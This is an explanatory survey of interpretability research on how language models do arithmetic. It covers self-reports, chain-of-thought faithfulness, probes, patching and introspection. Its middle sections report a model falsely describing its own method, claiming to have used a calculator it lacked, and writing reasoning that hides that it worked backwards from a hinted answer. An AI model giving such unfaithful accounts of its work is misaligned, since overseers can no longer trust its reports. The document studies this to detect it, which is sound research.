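All these tests can go wrong if researchers average over problems that a model solves in different ways. The psychologist Robert Siegler demonstrated this problem in *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies* (1987), a study of addition by children in kindergarten and the first two years of school. Earlier studies had found that the smaller of the two numbers best predicted how long children took. This fitted the theory that children count up from the larger number, saying "10, 11, 12" for 3+9.

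Siegler's average times also fitted the theory, even though the children reported counting up on only a little over a third of the problems. He had asked them after each problem how they had solved it, and on the rest they said they had remembered the answer, counted from one, broken the sum into easier parts or guessed. When he analysed the strategies separately, the theory predicted the times well where children said they had counted up and poorly where they said they had done something else.

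The same danger applies to language models. A score of 55% on short letter sums could come from an unreliable procedure that the model uses every time, or from a perfect one that it starts on just over half of the problems. Longer sums can distinguish the two, because accuracy falls rapidly with the unreliable procedure but not with the perfect one. Researchers can also separate common sums from rare ones, or sums with difficult carries from the rest, and test each prediction within its group. This helps only if the groups roughly match where the model changes method, which nobody can see from its answers.

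| Test | What it can exclude | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Another number base | A method tied entirely to base ten, or one that works equally well in every base | Practice with that base; errors in conversion |
| Letters for digits | A procedure that is equally reliable in any notation | Unfamiliar symbols and tokens; slips that add up |
| Swapped numbers | A method in which order can't matter | Ordinary slips, without a chance baseline |
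| Longer numbers | A table limited to shorter sums | Token grouping; copying errors; a change of method |
| Block left out of training | A rule that treats all digits and columns alike | Missing digit combinations |
| Output probabilities | A method that predicts a different ranking or margin | Formatting; overconfidence |
| Shared mistakes | Identical processing, if the mistakes differ consistently | Shared difficulty, training text and tokenisation |
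| Length of written steps | A written procedure that needs more steps than the text contains | Writing style; work done within each pass |

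## Can a model report how it did a sum?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. In fact, the model works out a rough total and an exact last digit in parallel.

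The researchers also drew an attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation. It had the same features as the graph for the bare sum. Part of the explanation is roughly right, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1, and the model doesn't finish the units before it starts on the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation and the calculation differ because the model learned them in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe column addition. It learned to do sums because training adjusted its weights until it predicted the right numbers. That process doesn't require the resulting circuit to match what people write about addition.

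This is one conversation with one model, released in October 2024. It shows that a model can get a sum right and then misdescribe its method, but not how often this happens. The researchers traced how the model produced the answer, 95, but not how it produced the explanation, so their account of where the explanation came from is plausible but untested. A model that did add in columns would presumably have given the same explanation.

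Haiku's explanation could have been accurate even though Haiku wrote it after the answer. Attention lets later forward passes read vectors from earlier positions, including the one where the model worked out the sum. Some trace of the calculation may therefore have been available when Haiku wrote the explanation, even if Haiku didn't use it.

People also misreport their own reasons. Van Duijn and colleagues cite 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

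### Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, steps a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Haiku, one faithful and two unfaithful.

In the faithful example, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it did this by computing the square root of 64.

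The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers think it guessed. They can't rule out a calculation that their method misses, such as one that favours numbers near 1 or −1, the most likely cosines of a random angle.

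In the other cosine example, the prompt said that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. (In radians, it is about 0.755.) The graph shows that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, although its written reasoning goes from the cosine to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's output moved away from 0.8.

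Someone without access to the model's internals could have discovered this by changing the hint. The researchers tried several suggested answers, and on the cosine problem Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whichever one they gave. On the square-root problem, it reached the correct answer every time, despite some second-guessing.

Removing or editing the written steps also tests whether an answer depends on them. Suppose a model has to find A, given that A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. It writes "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5", then "A = 6". If it fails when told to answer without writing steps, it needs the steps. If it still succeeds, it can do without them, but it may use them when it does write them.

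Editing the written steps gives more direct evidence. If you change "B = 5" to "B = 6" and the model then answers 7, its answer depends on the written value. If it still answers 6, either it got the value of B from somewhere else or it noticed the mistake.

Some models need written steps more than others. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) tested models on problems with up to five additions and subtractions, instructing them to give only the answer. Qwen2.5-72B still got more than half of the five-step problems right, but models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve multi-step problems this way without special training.

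### When does the answer appear?

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has the answer before it starts to write its steps. If it does, the steps may be a justification added for show. They gave nine models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, small problems like the one with A and B, along with three worked examples of how to set out the steps. The researchers trained a probe for every layer at every position in the text to read the value of each letter.

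They had first reported a neat division of labour. In an earlier version of the paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that models solve single-step parts such as B = 2 + 3 before they begin to write, and work out multi-step values while writing. The published version reverses the first half of this conclusion. These are the best probe scores for Qwen2.5-7B before it wrote any steps:

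| Value | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, which takes two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| An unneeded value, which takes one step (from a longer problem) | 99.1% | 43.7% |

In the published version, the researchers tested each probe only on sums that were not in its training data, to keep it from memorising answers. This probably explains much of the drop. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single-digit numbers have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would easily cover them all. A probe that could read the 2, the plus sign and the 3 might just have learned that this combination goes with 5.

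A score of 50.5% is still well above guessing among ten digits, so Qwen2.5-7B has some information about B before it writes. The probes reached 90% only when the model was about to write the value, and never for the unneeded value. The published results suggest that the models may not work out unneeded values at all, whereas the earlier version concluded that they worked out single-step values in advance even when they didn't need them.

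Kudo and colleagues then used patching to find out which activations affect the answer. They kept the text fixed and replaced the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem. Replacing activations in the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the other problem. Replacing those in the original question had little effect in Qwen2.5-7B, although some other models' answers depended weakly on them. The effect came mainly from the equation the model was completing and from the most recent one containing the necessary information.

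In an experiment in the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues tested the written steps directly by taking a problem with B = 2 + 4 and patching in activations from one with B = 2 + 3. The model gave the second problem's answer every time when it could write its own steps, and the original answer every time when it had to keep the original steps. So the patch affected the answer only through what the model wrote. It may not have transferred a finished 5, because it could have made the model copy a 3 into its steps instead of a 4.

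These problems are artificial and seem to need written steps. Kudo and colleagues mention other work in which researchers altered the written reasoning and found that the final answer did not depend on it enough to call the reasoning faithful. They also discuss a study in which a probe could predict the answer to sports questions before the reasoning began, presumably because the model could recall the facts. The probe did poorly on a logic task that required several steps.

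Even faithful steps leave out part of the method. "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" shows that the model worked out B before A, but not how it got from 2 + 3 to 5. Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the activations at each equals sign in word problems with written steps. In the best layers, the probes recovered the correct result of the step 80% to 90% of the time. Each written step therefore seems to involve a small internal calculation that the text doesn't describe.

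So Haiku's explanation of 36+59 could have been largely accurate if the model had written it before the answer. Later passes could then have read the carried 1 from the text and used it to get the 9. To check, you could change the text to say that nothing carries and see whether the answer becomes 85. Even if it did, the text wouldn't show how the model added 6 and 9 to get 15.

### Arithmetic that the model doesn't write down

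Models can also go through several steps of a calculation without writing any of them. Researchers at Anthropic found examples while looking for the part of a model's activity that it can put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, July 2026). The company's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this part with the thoughts that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

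Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model writes, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at position $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write.

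The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it immediately answered 49. At the last position, the intermediate result 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the network. The next intermediate result, 42, ranked first at about 79%, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these values affect the calculation at the same depths.

In another example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the copied sentence.

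The model might be able to report results such as 21 and 42, because they are in a form it can put into words. But the lens doesn't show how 4 + 17 became 21, and the model may not be able to report that.

Models use some information that isn't in this form. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed length, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written, but the researchers found no numbers in the lens while it did this. When they asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but it did not change where the model ended lines when it was only continuing the text.

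Haiku may be able to use its rough total and last digit in the calculation but not report them, as with the line length. The study didn't test this, and its results give one reason for caution about numbers. Swapping number words changed the results of later operations much less reliably than swapping countries did. The model may handle small numbers outside the part that the lens can detect, or the lens may not capture how the model represents them.

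The study also supports the view that written steps help the model reach its answer. The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet's score on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

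### Reports on planted thoughts

A model's report on its internal state is hard to check unless somebody knows what that state is, so researchers create a known one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that someone might inject thoughts into their activations. They then added the activation pattern for a concept in some trials and nothing in others. The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the right concept.

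For example, van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added the pattern for text in capital letters to a model's activations, and the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The researchers warn that "overly intense" may be an embellishment prompted by the question. So even a report that names the right concept can include details with no basis in the model's activations.

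False alarms seem to be rare. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that in this work production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. But the models named the right concept only occasionally.

A planted concept might also make the model more likely to write the matching word regardless of the question. The global workspace study provides some evidence against this. When the researchers planted "lightning" in the user's message, the model wrote the word where it was supposed to name the planted thought and not earlier in its reply. But the researchers had supplied the start of the reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, so this part of the experiment tested whether the model could name the concept, not whether it could tell that something was there.

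*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter design. The researchers inject a concept during the first part of a conversation and remove it before asking about it. The text of the first part is the same with and without the injection, so it gives no clue. Under some prompts, the models' responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. That information must have come from the activations left over from the first part.

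This doesn't show that the model represents its own state as a state. The planted concept might persist and influence the answer just as a word in the prompt would, which researchers call a first-order explanation. In a second-order explanation, the model would also represent the fact that it has the concept in its activations. *Latent Introspection* leaves the choice between these explanations to future experiments.

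*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes further evidence that models may only be detecting that something is unusual, because they can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. It also cites work in which models trained to report injected concepts could report ones left out of the training.

Another approach tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Binder and others, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it used information those records don't contain. But Van Duijn and colleagues call the overall evidence for such privileged access mixed.

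None of these experiments involves asking a model how it did a calculation. A model that names a planted concept reports one item in its activations, but to describe its method it would have to report which steps led to which results. A model could also correctly predict that it will get a long sum wrong without knowing anything about how it adds.

### When would a report be evidence?

A report of carrying is useful evidence only if the model is less likely to give it when it doesn't carry. Let $R$ be the report "I carried the 1", $C$ the possibility that the model carried, and $N$ the possibility that it didn't. By Bayes' theorem,

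$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(N\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid N)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(N)}$$

Suppose a model says it carried in 98% of the sums where it did and in 95% of the sums where it didn't. Its report then multiplies the odds that it carried by only 1.03. If the second figure were 10%, the report would multiply them by almost ten. We can't estimate either figure from Haiku's one wrong explanation, but a model that has mainly learned to repeat the explanation taught in school will be close to the first case.

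To measure these figures, researchers have to change the model's method and see whether its report changes too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this grounding and lists it as one of four criteria for an introspective report. The report must also be accurate, and the model must not infer its state from oddities in its own earlier text. The fourth criterion is that the report must come from a representation of the state itself, not from translating the state directly into words.

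For arithmetic, researchers could start with two versions of a model that give the same answers by different methods. Sah's technique of writing an exact addition circuit into a model's weights might provide such a pair. The researchers would confirm by intervention that the methods differ, then ask both versions how they got 95. If both reported carrying the 1, the reports wouldn't depend on the method used.

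Different reports from the original and altered versions would be more promising, but the new circuit might have disturbed the model's language in some unrelated way, so the altered version would have to describe its new method correctly. If the researchers had trained the model to give such reports, they would also need to test it on a method left out of that training, since it might otherwise have learned only to attach a stock description to each version.

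Researchers would also need to give the same questions and answers to a second model that has no access to the first model's activations. If the second model could identify the method equally well, the first might also be inferring it from the questions and answers, and its report would add no information beyond them.

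## How reliable is the evidence from inside the model?

Researchers who have a network's weights can record and change every activation, but the recordings are only numbers. The researchers still have to decide which numbers represent the "last digit" or "carry", and several incompatible interpretations may pass the same tests.

### Every explanation of a very small network

To find out how often this happens, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This is the same as addition modulo 2, one of the simplest kinds of arithmetic.

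Even a function as simple as XOR can be computed in more than one way. A network could check whether at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case where both are. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same answers for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

One of the two usual ways to look for such steps is a circuit-first search, in which researchers find a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret all of a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit together from layer to layer. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit,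 or about 45,500 in total.

In an algorithm-first search, researchers start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network. They patch the activations that supposedly hold a value and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both scored 100%, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

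As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

These totals overstate the number of different methods, because they include the same algorithm once for each set of neurons it fits. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which rule out few explanations, whereas adding two numbers below 100 involves 10,000 problems. Networks trained on several logic operations at once did have fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four operations. The problem also remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

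Later studies have looked for the same problem in language models, where nobody can list every explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices that researchers could defensibly make differently, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If arithmetic is similar, an explanation of 36+59 is more likely to be unique than an explanation of a sum whose answer the model is less sure of.

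If two groups of neurons both pass on the last digit, a researcher can pick the wrong group and still be right about the method. But if one group seems to pass on the last digit and the other a carry, the researcher doesn't know which method the model uses.

### When the translation does the work

A related problem concerns the step from activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write this step as a reversible map $\phi$, which rearranges the activations so that particular entries hold particular variables. A swap between two inputs then has three stages:

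$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}[\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}})\,]\big)$$

The researcher translates both sets of activations, replaces the entries for one variable, and translates the result back. Anderson's proof used a translation in much the same way, and placing no limits on the translation causes a similar problem here.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then work out the input from the activations and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, it can convert the result back into activations that make the network give the required answer. Because the map does the calculating, the match reveals nothing about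 the network's method.

The researchers also saw this in practice when they tested Pythia models on sentences that should end with one of two names. With a flexible map, a simple algorithm for this task matched the models perfectly even when they were untrained, with random weights. Linear maps, which can only combine activations by weighted sums, gave a near-perfect match only once the models were fully trained.

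Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps therefore avoids the worst of the problem, but it assumes that the network stores information in a form linear maps can find. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible $\phi$ should be.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues casts less doubt on the calendar study of Llama-3.1-8B than on most such studies. Feucht and colleagues used linear maps that picked out at most 16 directions, and their patches between month questions and sums worked even though they had fitted the maps to each task separately. The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so success in a new setting is evidence about the network.

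### Choosing among the explanations that remain

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could stop looking for a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. Similarly, in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Researchers who want a single explanation could set stricter requirements, such as that it cover all the network's states and give a causal reason for ignoring any component. They could also require it to pass several different kinds of test.

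Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which one was right in these experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an example where it cannot, because a symmetry of the network swaps the two smallest explanations. Any preference that respects the symmetry therefore ranks them equally.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out a different difficulty. Under the formal definition behind the swap test, an algorithm either matches a network or doesn't, but many real results are partial. For example, the patches from month questions did not always produce the expected sum.

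Usefulness is a sensible standard for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't show whether the model carried a 1. A more cautious response is to claim only what all the explanations that still fit the evidence have in common. For example, all of Moore's adding machines had to distinguish columns that carry from columns that don't.

### What each tool can miss

Flexibility is also a concern with probes, since a powerful one may calculate a quantity that the network never does. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Even a simple probe can find a structure that exists in the model but isn't used for the task, such as Llama's circular representation of the months.

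Adding a single number to the sample can change the result of a Fourier analysis. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a strong wave with period 2 in GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers, but not when they used 361. A Fourier transform checks only periods that fit a whole number of times into the sample, so it doesn't check a period of exactly 2 when the sample has 361 numbers. Patching later confirmed that the model uses this wave.

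An attribution graph is built using a stand-in for the model that doesn't copy its MLPs exactly. In the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the difference appears as an unexplained error. The graphs also take the attention weights from the real model as given, so they can show what information attention moved but not why the model attended to a particular position. Training the stand-in again may also produce different features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, a closely related tool.

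The apparent effect of switching neurons off can depend on how researchers measure it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced some of GPT-J's neurons with their averages, the logit of the correct answer rose on average, but accuracy fell. They suspect that the change helped a great deal on some problems and not at all on others.

A patch can also be too broad to show much. In Gemma 2 9B, the group of neurons that Baeumel and colleagues assigned to the hundreds digit made up 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer they used. Patching the group raised the probability of the intended digit by about 90 percentage points, but the researchers call this result "somewhat trivial" because they had replaced most of the computation.

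Finally, an intervention may need to be unnaturally strong to work. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge Llama's number circles to ten times their normal size to steer its month answers. Later layers may respond differently to a signal of normal strength. Exchanging activations between real prompts avoids this exaggeration, but it can still create combinations that never occur naturally. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether such combinations activate pathways that are normally dormant. Defenders of the method replied that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour.

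### Four accounts of Llama

Researchers have described addition in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models in four ways. The work on heuristic neurons and digit pathways used Llama 3. The work on helices and the shared module used Llama 3.1, so some differences between the descriptions may come from differences between the models.

| Account | Sums | What it identifies | Main causal evidence in Llama |
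|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons | Numbers below 1,000 | About 200 neurons per layer, mostly with simple rules | Switching off neurons hurts the problems their rules cover |
| Helices | Numbers below 100 | Numbers as positions on circles and a line | A fitted helix can replace an input; the effect is weaker for the sum |
| Digit pathways | Three-digit numbers, mostly without carries | Groups covering about 60% of MLP neurons | Swaps change only the intended digit in 33% to 68.5% of cases |
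| Shared module | Numbers up to 100, and calendar questions | 28 neurons in layer 18 | Switching them off cuts accuracy from 95% to 24% |

These accounts could largely describe one mechanism at different levels. Feucht and colleagues found a neuron in layer 18 that is active when an even and an odd number are added. It fits all three descriptions at once: it follows a heuristic ("the result is odd"), helps determine the units digit, and writes to the circle with period 2.

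The figures of 28 neurons and 60% of neurons also conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies selected neurons by different criteria. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varied with the digits in one column, which would include many that only react to a result. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write to the directions where the sum appears.

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when a patch changes only the last digit. Suppose a patch makes the last digit 1 in 347+231=578. If separate pathways supply the digits, the model should answer 571. If large circles supply an approximate total and small ones the last digit, it should answer 581, which is 3 away from 578, while 571 is 7 away. The published example, in which 578 became 573, doesn't distinguish these two accounts, because 573 and 583 are equally close to 578. A bag of heuristics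 could give either 571 or 581, depending on whether its neurons respond to fixed ranges such as 570 to 579.

Carrying provides another test. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that a separate part of the network handles carries. If so, copying the carry from 36+59 into 31+42 should give 83 instead of 73. A method that works purely with circles has no separate carry to copy.

The Clock is the most doubtful part of the helix account for Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark say all three of their models use it, but they also think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. One reason is that some neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama look unlike any in GPT-J. Llama could have helices, heuristic neurons and a shared module without adding angles as the Clock does.

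The shared module may also be limited to addition. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 highest-ranked neurons in each digit group for addition and subtraction, and found that only 9% to 20% overlapped. This suggests that a question such as "what month is four months before July?" would rely largely on other neurons. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions that count backwards.

### Checking internal accounts against outputs

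An account of a model's internal steps should also fit the mistakes it makes. When GPT-J gets a sum of two numbers below 100 wrong, it answers with a number more than half the time. Of these answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. A typical mistake would be answering 85 for 36+59.

Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected the obvious explanation for GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low, which is that the model dropped a carry. A carry can only be dropped when the units digits add up to at least 10, and they found that such sums were not significantly more common among these mistakes than among the model's other numerical mistakes. This test requires only a list of the model's answers.

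They then looked at the logits, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above or below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to decrease for larger numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the mistakes, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The mistakes also fit other methods that get the last digit right more reliably than the size of the answer.

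Outputs can refute an internal account that looks convincing. In GPT-J, a straight line fits the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model might therefore add numbers by adding their positions on this line. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this, choosing the number nearest to each result. For answers below 100, the method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time, so the model can't be getting most of its answers this way.

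Interventions depend on outputs too, because researchers judge them by what the model writes afterwards, such as the 14 in the calendar study.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose a model answers 95 to 36+59, and researchers suspect that it works out the last digit separately. How much they can conclude depends on what evidence they have besides correct answers.

| Evidence added to correct answers | What it supports |
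|---|---|
| A probe can read the 5 before the model writes its answer | The information is available, but the model may not use it |
| An attribution graph shows a path for the last digit | A specific hypothesis about this prompt, which still needs a test in the real model |
| Switching off the path damages the answer | The model needs something in the path, though not necessarily the last digit |
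| Swapping in the path from a sum that ends in 3 gives 93 | The path carries the last digit, for this model and this kind of prompt |
| The same swap works on new kinds of problem | The result doesn't depend on a map that the researchers fitted to their examples |
| The account also predicts which sums the model gets wrong without any intervention | The path probably plays this role in normal use as well |

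If the two kinds of evidence disagree, the account needs revision. For example, if the swaps work but the model's mistakes are not the ones the account predicts, the researchers may have found a real path that contributes only part of the answer, or one that the model uses only for some sums.

The internal evidence often comes from an open model, while the outputs come from a closed one. If both models make the same unusual mistakes, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the closed model uses the same method as the open one. Only someone with access to the closed model's weights can test that hypothesis by intervention.
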